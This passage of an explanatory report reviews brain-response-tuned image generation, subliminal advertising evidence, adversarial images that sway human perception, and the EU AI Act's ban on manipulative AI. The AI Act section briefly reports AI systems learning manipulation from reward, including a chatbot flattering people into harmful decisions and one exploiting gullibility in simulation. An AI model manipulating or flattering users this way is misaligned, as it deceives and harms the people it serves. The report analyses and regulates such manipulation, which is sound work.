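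The researchers did run new scans for the amygdala, using five sets of 65 pictures. Three sets came from 72,000 photographs and contained those with the highest predicted amygdala response, those with the lowest, and neutral ones with predictions closest to average. NeuroVolve turned each neutral photograph into two new images, one meant to raise the response and one meant to lower it. For each new image, the researchers generated five candidates and kept the one that a second encoding model scored as most effective. The "high" images mostly showed faces with strong expressions, including smiles and open mouths with visible teeth. The "low" ones mostly showed buildings and vehicles, with no people.

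The researchers scanned seven people and excluded one for moving too much. None of the remaining six had contributed to the encoding models. They saw each of the 325 pictures twice, for two seconds at a time, and pressed a button when a picture repeated the one before it. The table compares the amygdala's average responses.

| Comparison | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Generated "high" images and neutral photographs | Generated images higher | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
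| Best "high" photographs and neutral photographs | "High" photographs higher | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Generated "high" images and best "high" photographs | No significant difference | 0.87 |
| Generated "low" images and neutral photographs | Generated images lower, but not significantly | 0.088 |
| Best "low" photographs and neutral photographs | "Low" photographs lower | 0.002 |
| Generated "low" images and best "low" photographs | No significant difference | 0.74 |

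NeuroVolve could thus turn a picture that left amygdala activity near its average into one that raised it. This is impressive because the predictions came from eight people's scans and held up in six others, even though the amygdala's signal is weak. The evidence that generated images can lower amygdala activity is less clear.

The tiny p-values are weaker evidence about people in general than they seem, because Chen and colleagues averaged the six participants' responses to each picture and then compared the pictures. The tests show that the sets differed for these six people, not how many others would respond in the same way. Pictures of the same kind also appeared together in blocks, and fMRI responses are slow enough to overlap, so the 65 responses in a set may not be fully independent.

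The comparison with the best photographs matters most for the superstimulus claim, and NeuroVolve's images showed no measurable advantage over them. Tinbergen's birds preferred the dummy to the real egg, but a company could find photographs as effective as NeuroVolve's images by sorting a large enough collection.

A stronger effect is still possible. A p-value of 0.87 does not prove that two sets are equal, and Chen and colleagues did not test the most extreme images they could make. For each image, they used the earliest version that reached 95 percent of the largest predicted change, because later versions tended to look alike. They also tuned the images to an average of eight brains rather than to the viewer's own. Images fully optimized for one viewer's brain might have a stronger effect, or they might only exploit the encoding model's errors more.

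Of 378 brain regions, 78 responded differently to the generated "high" images than to the "high" photographs. The generated images drew stronger responses in several mid-level visual areas, perhaps because of their bright colors and textures, while the photographs drew stronger responses in areas that process movement, bodies and social interaction. Two pictures can therefore affect the amygdala equally and still be experienced quite differently.

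### What amygdala activity leaves open

Chen and colleagues found that the images changed activity in the amygdala, but they report no ratings or choices that would show whether anyone enjoyed the images, feared them or wanted to see more. Inferring a feeling from activity in a brain area is risky because the same area takes part in many mental states. The amygdala, for example, responds to both pleasant and threatening things.

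An invented example shows how far off such an inference can be. Suppose a viewer's amygdala responds strongly to 80 percent of frightening pictures, 60 percent of cheerful ones and 10 percent of dull ones. If a feed contains 5 frightening pictures, 45 cheerful ones and 50 dull ones, it will respond strongly to 4 frightening pictures, 27 cheerful ones and 5 dull ones. Only one strong response in nine comes from a frightening picture, even though frightening pictures are the most likely to cause one.

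Tuning for amygdala response in NeuroVolve mostly produced expressive faces, which advertisers and magazine editors had learned to use without brain scans. A stronger amygdala response is not by itself evidence of manipulation.

The method could also have medical uses. Gu and colleagues hope that images might one day be used as a treatment to change brain activity without surgery or magnetic stimulation. Treating anxiety this way would presumably require lowering the amygdala's activity, but NeuroVolve's images lowered it less effectively than they raised it.

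### Steering images with EEG

EEG is cheaper than fMRI and fast enough to steer image generation while someone is watching. In the MindPilot experiment, Li and colleagues used it to move generated images toward a picture the participant had memorized. Participants studied the target for a minute, then saw each candidate image for five seconds while 59 scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity.

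The researchers left four of the ten participants out of the correlation analyses because of poor recordings, but they report no numerical threshold for what counted as poor. A threshold fixed in advance would have removed the worry that the exclusions happened to favor the result.

It is also unclear how much of the signal came from the brain. To keep up in real time, the system skipped the standard but slow method of removing signals from eye movements and muscle activity, which scalp electrodes easily pick up. People may look around a picture differently when it resembles the one they are holding in mind, in which case the system was responding partly to their eye movements.

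In a control experiment, Li and colleagues compared images guided by EEG features with images chosen without guidance. On a measure of similarity to the target, the guided images scored 0.71 and the unguided ones 0.57. A version with direct access to the target's features scored 0.78. This suggests that the EEG features contain useful information. But the results for the ten participants compare early rounds with later ones rather than guided images with unguided ones. They are therefore weaker evidence that each person's EEG was responsible for any improvement.

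In MindPilot's emotion experiment, the participants' ratings, not their EEG, steered the images. The system could draw on 127 existing pictures, most of them from a database for emotion research, so some of the rise in rated pleasantness may have come from finding pleasant pictures rather than making them. The experiment shows that asking people what they like can help a system please them, but this can be done without EEG.

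### Predicting responses without a sensor

In *NEvo*, Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026) tuned two-second videos to predicted brain responses alone. Their system assembles a prompt from a menu of options such as subjects, lighting and camera movements, generates the video, and scores it by the predicted response of a chosen brain area. It keeps the top 30 percent of each batch of 20 prompts, then mixes and mutates them to make the next batch. To save time, it uses 400 trials to find a good still image, then another 200 to find the best way to set it in motion.

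The results again fit what neuroscientists know. Videos for a motion-sensitive area were full of movement, and videos for an area involved in social perception showed social interactions. On average, the videos' predicted responses ranked above those of nearly all the clips in a large collection of real videos. Tang and colleagues did not scan anyone to test these predictions, though, and NeuroVolve's results are a reason for caution. Its images for visual areas also had higher predicted responses than the best photographs, for most people and areas. But when NeuroVolve's researchers tested its images for the amygdala in a scanner, the responses were only about as strong as those to photographs.

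Meta's TRIBE v2 is a more general encoding model that handles video, sound and language together. Three existing AI models turn these inputs into features twice a second. Another network combines the features over 100-second windows and predicts the fMRI response once a second. According to d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, the model was trained on 452 hours of scans from 25 people, out of a dataset of about 1,118 hours from 720 people. The researchers used scans from the other 695 people to test the model. Meta announced that the model draws on scans of more than 700 volunteers, and summaries often wrongly state that it was trained on 720 people.

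For one group of 176 people watching films, the model's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, although it had not trained on data from any of them. The typical participant's own scan matched that average only about half as well, because one person's scan contains noise and personal quirks. The model also located the brain areas that respond to faces, places, bodies and written words. Its accuracy was still rising as the researchers added training data.

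According to d'Ascoli and colleagues, TRIBE v2 also covers eight deep regions, including the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, a small structure important for reward. Its accuracy there is a half to a third of its accuracy on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The researchers acknowledge that the model treats the brain as a passive observer. It predicts responses to a film but not what the viewer will do next.

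Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, found that the released model's map of the cortex also has gaps. When Strawa fed it standard test patterns, its predicted response to moving dots appeared in the right place. The brain's main motion area covers 0.42 percent of the cortex but contained 22 percent of the most motion-sensitive points. However, the model's predictions for early visual cortex were the same whether a pattern appeared on the left or the right. In a real brain, each half of the visual cortex responds to the opposite side of the view. The model loses this difference because Meta's researchers average the video features over the whole frame to save memory. An advertiser therefore could not rely on its predictions to decide whether to put a logo on the left or the right. The model also lacked the usual map of high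 and low tones in the hearing areas, which this averaging does not explain.

### Scoring content with a predicted brain

Outside developers have built tools on TRIBE v2. NeuralPrint's *Documentation* describes a service that predicts brain activity in response to video, audio or text. An advertiser could run two versions of a commercial through such a tool and broadcast the one with the stronger predicted response. If a video generator produced the versions, this would be best-of-n sampling, with an encoding model used to score each one.

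TUN reports that Meta released the model for non-commercial use only, so a company that wanted to sell advertising scores based on it would need separate permission or its own model. Customers would also need to know which version they were getting. NeuralPrint lists 29,286 brain locations, the total for the cortex and the deep regions in Meta's paper. The version in a software package called the Brain Encoding Response Generator lists only the 20,484 locations on the cortex, so it leaves out the nucleus accumbens.

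Computing time is not much of an obstacle. In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) needed 6 to 13 minutes on a graphics chip to process the first minute of each video. At that rate, scoring 1,000 versions of a one-minute ad would take roughly 100 to 220 hours on one chip, or 2 to 4.5 hours on fifty. It is less clear whether the scores predict anything a company cares about. Sahu and Pandey warn against the growing practice of using encoding models as ready-made predictors of engagement, and they tested whether it works.

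### The test on 48 YouTube videos

The result applies to TRIBE v2, because that is the model they downloaded. Their July 2026 paper instead describes the model as the winner of a 2025 competition, which was the first version of TRIBE. They used the cortex-only version of v2, which predicts an average viewer's response.

Sahu and Pandey took the root mean square of the 20,484 predictions for each second of a video's first minute, as a measure of how strongly the video drives the cortex as a whole. They compared the resulting curve with YouTube's "most replayed" graph, which shows the moments viewers go back to.

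Viewers often replay openings, and predicted brain responses often fade during a clip, so the replay and predicted-response curves could match even if the model captured nothing about the content. To prevent this, the researchers removed the smooth trend over time from both curves and correlated what was left. The average correlation was 0.058, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The loudness of the soundtrack did about as well, at 0.040.

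With 48 videos, the test could not rule out a very weak relationship, but a correlation above about 0.14 is unlikely. Noise in the replay graph does not explain the result, since two halves of the graph's data points agreed well. Analyzing visual, auditory and other parts of the cortex separately did not reveal a relationship either.

Sahu and Pandey trained another model to predict replays from the predicted brain activity. On videos it had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the real replay graph, which they could have reported as a success. But they got the same 0.47 without the brain activity, by predicting the average replay curve of the other videos. After a stricter correction for time, the brain-based predictions matched a video's own graph no better than the graphs of unrelated videos (0.14 against 0.15). A company selling attention scores could publish the 0.47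 in good faith if it had not run these checks.

One reason for the failure may be that a model of one average viewer cannot show how similarly people respond. Suppose every viewer responds to one scene with a strength of 0.5, while half respond to another with a strength of 1 and the rest not at all. The average is the same for both scenes, but viewers respond alike only to the first. This difference may matter, because Dmochowski and colleagues found in 2014 that audiences preferred material that produced similar brain responses across viewers.

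Sahu and Pandey tried to avoid this problem by building separate encoding models for four people. The similarity between the four predicted responses did not correlate with replays either (−0.04). But the models' predictions correlated only weakly with real scans (about 0.15), so this second test is inconclusive. Averaging can't be the whole explanation anyway, because the replay graph is also an average over many viewers.

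The researchers also checked the features that TRIBE v2 converts into predicted brain activity. Predictions from the video features matched a video's own replay graph slightly better than other videos' graphs (0.12 against 0.05), but the difference was not quite significant. If that result holds up, an engineer could predict replays better by working directly from the video, without the brain model.

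### Forecasting hits from measured brain activity

Real brain scans have a better record. Sahu and Pandey summarize several studies in which a small group's brain activity helped forecast the behavior of a much larger population, adding to what people's stated preferences could predict. Berns and Moore found in 2012 that activity in the nucleus accumbens and related reward areas predicted which songs would become popular. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson reported in 2017 that such activity predicted which crowdfunding projects would succeed. Also in 2017, Scholz and colleagues used activity in reward areas and part of the prefrontal cortex to predict the sharing of New York Times articles.

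These studies measured activity in or around the nucleus accumbens, which the released TRIBE v2 leaves out. Sahu and Pandey tested the predicted response of nearby parts of the cortex that help assign value, without success, but these regions are a poor substitute for the accumbens. The earlier studies also used real responses, which vary between people and from moment to moment in ways an encoding model may miss.

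The studies also differed in whether they aimed to predict which songs would sell or which ten seconds of a song people would replay. Sahu and Pandey also checked whether the average predicted response could rank whole videos, and found a correlation of −0.09 with the number of views. But every video in their sample was already popular, with between 80,000 and 9 billion views, so the comparison could not show whether the model can distinguish popular videos from unpopular ones.

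Even if brain activity predicted hits well, that would not show that a generator could produce them. The song and crowdfunding studies predicted the success of things people had already made. The correlation might not hold for songs generated solely to raise accumbens activity, because the generator could find sounds that do so without making anyone want to buy the record.

Sahu and Pandey propose building an encoding model that includes the deep reward areas, using scans that researchers can request. Accuracy will probably be the main difficulty, since even Meta's full model predicts activity in these areas much less accurately than in the cortex.

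## Influence below awareness

Someone looking at a picture optimized for her amygdala's response can still see that it shows a grinning face. An influence she could not detect would be harder to guard against, and people have worried about hidden messages since the 1950s. But people often use the word "subliminal", which also has a legal meaning in the EU's AI Act, for three situations with very different evidence behind them.

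A person may not perceive the stimulus, such as a word flashed too quickly to see. She may perceive it but miss its influence, as when background music slows her breathing while she works. Or she may not know what the sender wants, as when a film's hero drives a certain car because its manufacturer paid for the placement.

### Vicary's cinema

On September 12, 1957, the market researcher James Vicary told a press conference that he had flashed "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey. Each message lasted 1/3000 of a second, and the messages appeared every five seconds during the film. *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research* (Messaris, 2013) recounts the claim that popcorn sales rose by 57.5 percent and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1 percent among 45,699 customers over six weeks. The *Nation* called the technique the most alarming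 discovery since the Gatling gun.

Vicary never published the study. *Subliminal Messages* (Vokey, 2013) reports that an independent company tested the device and found no increase in sales of either product. In 1962 Vicary admitted that the amount of data he had was "too small to be meaningful". Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* reports that he called the experiment "a gimmick". Britain and Australia had banned subliminal advertising because of the experiment.

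The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation ran its own test in 1958, flashing "Call Now" 352 times during a popular Sunday-night program, but nobody called. About 500 viewers wrote in. None of them guessed the message, but almost half said the program had made them hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about the popcorn claim.

Messaris notes that ordinary films could not have shown Vicary's messages without viewers noticing. A single frame lasts 1/24 of a second, long enough for people to notice that something appeared, even if they can't read it. Laboratory researchers avoid this by showing a word or logo for about 1/60 of a second between "masks", patterns of random dots that interrupt the brain's processing of the image. An app could do the same on a modern phone, but users would see the dots flicker.

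### Self-help tapes and thirsty drinkers

By the early 1990s, Americans were spending about $50 million a year on self-help tapes with messages too faint to hear. Greenwald and colleagues tested some of these tapes in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991). For a month, 237 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem listened to the tapes as the manufacturers recommended. The researchers had switched some of the labels, so some people who thought they were playing a memory tape were playing a self-esteem tape, and vice versa.

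Neither kind of tape had its claimed effect. Participants' memory and self-esteem both improved whichever tape they used, which the researchers attributed to a placebo effect. More than a third believed they had improved in the way the label promised. People can therefore be confident that a hidden influence has worked on them when it has not.

The best-known positive result is in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (Karremans, Stroebe and Claus, 2006). While participants worked on a visual task, the researchers flashed either "Lipton Ice" or a meaningless string of similar letters 25 times. Participants then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. The hidden brand name made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty. Veltkamp, Custers and Aarts (2010) describe similar findings, including one in which the hidden words were simply related to drinking. If these results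 are right, a hidden word can influence how people act on a need they already have, a much smaller effect than Vicary claimed.

Findings that hidden words influence people without their awareness may not be right. To check that participants had not seen the words, researchers often just asked them or had them try to identify the words. In *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013) note that critics think these methods miss some people who did see something.

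A later attempt to repeat the finding failed. Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice* describes two experiments with a well-known drink. The first, with 230 people, gave some hints of an effect. The second, with 146 people whom the researchers had made as thirsty as possible, found none. If half of those 146 people saw the brand name, the experiment had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the brand's share of choices from 50 to 72 percent, but it could easily have missed a rise to 55 percent.

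In *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (1996), Trappey combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.0585, close to zero, between subliminal advertising and what people chose. If a choice between two products were otherwise even, that would mean about 53 percent of people who received the hidden message chose the advertised product, compared with 47 percent of those who did not. Trappey concludes that subliminal advertising is ineffective. That is a fair description of its effect on one shopper, but a difference of six percentage points would be valuable to a soft drinks company if the effect were real and held outside the laboratory.

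### How much a hidden logo can do

Whether a stimulus can affect people who don't perceive it depends on what "not perceiving" means. Vokey distinguishes the subjective threshold, below which people believe they are only guessing, from the lower, objective threshold, below which their guesses are no better than chance. In 1884, Peirce and Jastrow found that they could judge tiny differences in pressure on their fingertips better than chance while convinced that they were guessing. Vokey finds no convincing evidence that anything below the objective threshold affects people, and he puts Vicary's flashes and the self-help tapes well below it.

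Stimuli between the two thresholds measurably affect how people process words. Muscarella and colleagues showed 24 people familiar logos, such as the McDonald's arches, for 17 milliseconds between masks. Participants then saw a string of letters and pressed a key to show whether it was a real word. Responses took about half a second. The table shows how much faster they were when the logo matched the word than when it did not.

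| Time from logo to word | Brand name (such as "McDonald's") | Related word (such as "hamburger") |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 seconds | 55 ms faster | 21 ms faster |
| 1 second | 39 ms faster | 6 ms faster (not significant) |
| 5 seconds | 26 ms faster | 12 ms faster (not significant) |

Five seconds is a long time for this kind of effect, which in most studies disappears within a few hundred milliseconds. But while the logo reliably sped up recognition of the brand's own name, its effect on related words was clear only at the shortest delay. An advertiser would need the arches to make people think of hamburgers and then buy one. The researchers call this condition "minimally conscious" because some participants may have glimpsed part of a logo, but they also found effects in a second experiment with stricter hiding.

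A few studies have reported longer-lasting effects. Muscarella and colleagues cite one by Capa and colleagues in which hidden words about studying improved students' performance on a difficult task for more than 25 minutes. This happened only when the researchers had paired the hidden words with visible positive ones.

In 2009, Van den Bussche, Reynvoet and Van den Noortgate combined many experiments on hidden words. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the average effect in those experiments as 0.80 standard deviations, which is large. Trappey's correlation is equivalent to about 0.12 standard deviations. Hidden stimuli thus have a substantial effect on how quickly people process a word a moment later, but a tiny, uncertain effect on what they choose.

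### Pictures altered to mislead a vision model

Hidden words have to say something that people can read. Alterations made by software need not mean anything to a human reader. A vision model assigns a probability to each category it knows, such as "bear" or "truck". With the same kind of step-by-step search that finds pictures to excite a brain area, software can adjust the pixels in a photograph of a bear until the model mistakes it for a truck. Such pictures are called adversarial images. The software keeps the alteration small by requiring that

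$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

where x is the original value of a color in pixel i, on a scale from 0 to 255, and x′ is the new one. To most people, the result looks like the same bear with some faint noise.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people respond to this noise as the models do. In the first experiment, originally reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed and colleagues, 2018), 38 people saw a picture for about 1/15 of a second and chose between two categories, such as dog and cat. They made more mistakes when the software had altered a picture of a dog toward "cat".

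Any damage to a picture could cause mistakes, so the researchers also showed pictures with the same noise flipped upside down. Flipping keeps the amount and texture of the noise but breaks its match with the picture, and the noise no longer fools the models. People made 4 to 9 percentage points more mistakes with the matching noise than with the flipped noise. This control is imperfect because the matching noise might still cover a telling detail, such as a dog's snout. The alterations were also fairly large, with ε at 32.

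Later experiments used smaller alterations, with ε between 2 and 16, and no time limit. In the most convincing one, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side. For example, the software might have altered one copy of a picture of an omelet toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". The researchers sometimes asked which copy looked more like a cat, and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People's answers to the two questions differed systematically even though the pictures were the same, so blur or damage cannot explain the results.

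At ε = 2, less than 1 percent of the color scale, people picked the models' favored version 52 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. Averaged over all four alteration sizes, the figure was between 55 and 57 percent. The alterations influenced people, but far less than they influenced a vision model that had played no part in making them. That model picked the favored version 85 percent of the time at ε = 2.

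It is less clear that this happened below awareness. The experiments recorded which picture people chose but did not establish that the alterations were invisible to them. In a control test, altered pictures looked more distorted than pictures with flipped noise, although this did not explain people's choices. Participants also knew that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's, which may have made them look more closely at the noise than people would look at an advertisement.

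In an earlier critique, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers examined more obviously strange adversarial images and found that agreement between people and models was weak and depended on which images and answers the researchers offered. When they controlled for such details, agreement fell almost to chance. The two-question design addresses part of this objection, but people still have to choose between two odd answers.

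### Stronger alterations and useful ones

Alterations made with a different kind of model can have much stronger effects. Engineers can make a vision model "robust" by training it on adversarial images until small alterations no longer fool it easily. An alteration that does fool such a model tends to look meaningful to people too. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used robust models to find alterations that strongly changed which object people reported seeing, including changes toward a category the researchers had picked in advance. The alterations were still small by the usual measures, in a range where researchers had assumed human vision was stable.

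These people consciously saw a different object, so they were not responding to something invisible. But they could not tell from the picture that someone had altered it, or why. That could matter for a photograph offered as evidence, although ordinary editing software can already turn one object into another.

In follow-up work, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) uses subtle image alterations to steer activity in high-level visual areas of the brain. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses pictures that lie on the border between two of a model's categories. People disagree about what they see in these pictures, and the paper uses them to manipulate those disagreements. This comes closer to alterations designed for one viewer, but it is much easier to change what someone sees in an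 already ambiguous picture than in a clear photograph.

The same technique can help people learn. *L-WISE*, a related project involving DiCarlo and Gaziv, uses a model to choose and enhance training pictures so that beginners can tell the categories apart more easily. A medical student might start with skin lesions whose distinguishing features the software has exaggerated, then move on to ordinary photographs. The method doesn't depend on secrecy, since she would benefit even if she knew exactly what the software was doing.

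### From a forced choice to a purchase

A two-percentage-point bias in a forced choice does not mean that an altered advertisement would raise sales by two points. In Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, both pictures showed the same omelet, so participants had little except the noise to base a choice on. When people had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made few mistakes, even with the largest of these alterations. A shopper's choice also depends on prices, habits and needs. Discover's *Social Priming* makes a similar point about priming, the effect of one stimulus on the response to a later one. A trivial prompt can sway someone's choice between two equally good options because she has no better reason to prefer either.

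If the 52 percent carried over to purchases, which is a generous assumption, a shopper evenly torn between two brands would choose the favored one 52 percent of the time. A shopper who normally buys one brand 95 percent of the time would still buy it 94.6 percent of the time if the same proportional change in the odds worked against it.

Veerabadran and colleagues argue that even a weak effect could matter across a population, because software can produce the alterations automatically and aim them at a chosen result. The total effect depends mostly on how many people are undecided. If a million shoppers are evenly split between two options in their own minds, a two-point shift changes 20,000 purchases. If only one viewer in a thousand is that undecided when she sees the picture, a million viewings change 20. Meta's AdLlama gained about 2,000 clicks per million views by rewriting text that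 everyone could read. Clicks are not purchases, but a company would need a good reason to choose invisible noise over readable text.

Repeated exposure might strengthen the effect or make people stop responding. In existing studies of repetition, neither a month of self-help tapes nor 352 flashes of "Call Now" had any effect. However, both probably used messages too faint or brief to perceive at all, whereas the altered pictures did affect people. Nobody seems to have tested whether seeing such pictures every day changes a belief or a habit. Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether alterations that make a picture seem more like a cat could also make a politician look more trustworthy.

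A large platform could easily test for such an effect, since detecting a change from 50 to 52 percent takes about 10,000 people in each group of an A/B test. A generator tuned to clicks might even produce such alterations without anyone intending it, and its developers would see only slightly more clicks.

### Seeing the content but missing its effect

The evidence is strongest for influence from things people perceive but whose effects they don't notice. In the slot machine experiments, changing the sound after a loss changed how often some players thought they had won. A player who realized the sounds were inflating her estimate could have corrected it. Mild dark patterns more than doubled acceptance of a data protection plan without noticeably worsening people's mood. These effects are larger than any that subliminal advertising has reliably produced, and they involve decisions that resemble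 real ones. The studies' main weakness as evidence of unnoticed influence is that researchers rarely ask participants what they think influenced them.

Some research on unnoticed influence is less solid. In a famous 1996 experiment, Bargh and colleagues had participants rearrange sentences containing words related to old age, and reported that the participants then walked more slowly. Participants could read the words but supposedly did not notice their effect. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to their methods and analysis in advance, have largely failed to reproduce such findings.

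Dai and colleagues are more positive about priming in general. They combined 351 studies and found an average effect on behavior of 0.37 standard deviations, which held up when they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But that average mixes visible and hidden stimuli, and statistical adjustments cannot fully correct for weak studies. They also cite an earlier analysis of reminders of money, which found significant effects in published and unpublished studies but not in preregistered ones.

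Not knowing the sender's aim is probably the most common kind of unawareness. Few people scrolling through a feed know which reactions it rewards. To show that this makes them easier to influence, researchers would have to compare them with people who do know. Product placement allows a partial test because a brand can appear openly or discreetly. Messaris describes an experiment with a specially made video game in which obvious placement made a product easier to remember without making it less appealing. Advertisers may therefore gain little by hiding what they are selling.

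## The EU ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation. Both apply only if a system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it. Few of the systems that companies now tune to people's reactions clearly meet that condition.

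### What Article 5(1)(a) prohibits

A system violates Article 5(1)(a) only if all of the following are true:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behavior of a person or group.
4. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
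5. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behavior, and from that behavior to the harm. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out how the European Commission interprets each element. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

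The Act does not define subliminal techniques. The Commission's examples include images flashed too briefly to notice, messages masked by other sounds, and pictures hidden inside pictures. The Commission also counts techniques that leave people unaware of how an influence works or how it affects their decisions. That could cover slow music that calms a listener who doesn't notice its effect. In *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (2023), the philosopher Juan Pablo Bermúdez and colleagues had proposed a similarly broad definition in response to critics who thought the term too narrow to cover most manipulation by AI.

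Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. One of the Commission's examples is background sound or images that make users anxious. Despite the word "purposefully", no person has to intend the manipulation. The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they earn higher scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A chatbot that learned from thumbs-up ratings to flatter people into decisions that seriously harm them could therefore fall under the ban. The ban doesn't cover "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions, but it is unclear when manipulation learned from rewards would count as incidental.

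Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to get money. A chatbot that occasionally invents a fact generally doesn't count as deceptive if its provider has warned users and added safeguards.

The ban originally covered subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers added manipulative and deceptive techniques after amendments from the European Parliament. They also extended the ban to systems that distort behavior without being meant to.

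The Commission bases its interpretation of "material distortion" on consumer law. The influence must be substantial, and authorities normally ask how it would affect an average member of the group the system targets. They do not have to show what percentage of people it misled. If a system tailors its influence to each person, authorities can look at specific individuals instead. This matters for chatbots because a model that manipulated only 2 percent of its users might seem harmless if judged by its effect on the average user.

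To make an informed decision, people need to know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the system might affect their behavior. Few people scrolling through a feed know all of this. But the ban applies only if the technique itself impairs the decision, so a user's lack of knowledge is not enough for a violation.

### When small harms add up

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The European Commission judges whether harm is significant by its severity, duration and reversibility, and by how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Injuries and serious illness count, while bruises and temporary discomfort usually do not.

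The Commission also notes that psychological harm may accumulate before anyone notices it, and that brief, reversible effects may be significant if they happen often. For addiction-like behavior, the harm can appear at any time, as long as it is reasonably likely to occur. Suppose an app keeps a woman up 20 minutes past her usual bedtime every night. One late night is trivial, but over a year she loses about 120 hours of sleep, and an authority could take that total into account.

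The ban is a poor fit for systems that have slight effects on a great many people. The number of people affected is relevant, but the Commission also writes that individual effects should always be "material and significant". An app that wastes one minute for each of a million people wastes nearly two years in total without significantly harming anyone.

### Age, disability and poverty

Article 5(1)(b) also requires a material distortion of behavior and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that members of the protected groups often have less capacity to make such decisions in the first place. The system must exploit a vulnerability that results from one of three things:

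- **Age.** This covers everyone under 18, and older people whose cognitive abilities may have declined.
- **Disability.** This covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments.
- **A specific social or economic situation.** Extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority are examples. Temporary unemployment, heavy debt and migration status may also count.

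One of the Commission's examples of banned AI is a game that analyzes each child's behavior and gives personalized, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Another is an algorithm that shows ads for predatory financial products to people in poor postcodes. Targeting people by what phone they own or how often they travel would not fall under the ban, even though both can indicate income.

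Article 5(1)(b) does not cover loneliness, because anyone can experience it. It presumably does not cover gullibility either, which a chatbot trained on approval learned to exploit in simulation. Authorities would have to use Article 5(1)(a) against AI that exploits either one.

### Brain-computer interfaces and virtual reality

EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the aims of the law and help courts interpret it but create no rules of their own. Recital 29 of the AI Act mentions machine-brain interfaces and virtual reality as technologies that could make manipulation easier because they allow more control over what a person sees and hears. A virtual reality headset, for example, can fill someone's whole field of view, whereas a phone leaves the rest of the room visible.

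A headset can also measure its wearer's reactions, which a closed loop needs, but the recital does not mention this. The European Commission comes closer with the example of a game that users control through headgear that detects brain activity. In this example, AI could secretly train the users' brains to reveal sensitive information, such as bank details. The AI would be used to steal information rather than to tune content to reactions, and the Commission stresses that the ban does not cover brain interfaces in general.

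The Commission warns that AI systems can make manipulation more effective by adapting to a person's circumstances and weaknesses. This warning applies to closed-loop systems whether or not they use a headset.

### Lawful persuasion

The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from persuasion mainly by openness and respect for people's choices. Someone who persuades openly may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but gives accurate information and leaves others free to judge it. Consent can also matter. For example, an app may use subliminal techniques to teach a language if it explains what it is doing and users freely agree.

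An AI system that secretly measures people's reactions can count as manipulative. The Commission describes an advertising system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. It calls this manipulation, but the ban would apply only if the harm were significant.

Other examples show how much that condition permits. A music platform may infer listeners' moods and choose matching songs if it avoids giving them too much depressing music. A chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. Recital 29 also protects lawful medical treatment, and states that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

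Laboratory research is exempt from the ban, including research on subliminal influence. Scientists can therefore scan people's brains while showing them images tuned to the amygdala. But the exemption for product development does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company could not use it to A/B test a harmful system on ordinary users.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025. The Commission published its guidelines two days later, and they have been available in all official EU languages since July 29, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. National market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, enforce the bans, and anyone can complain to them.

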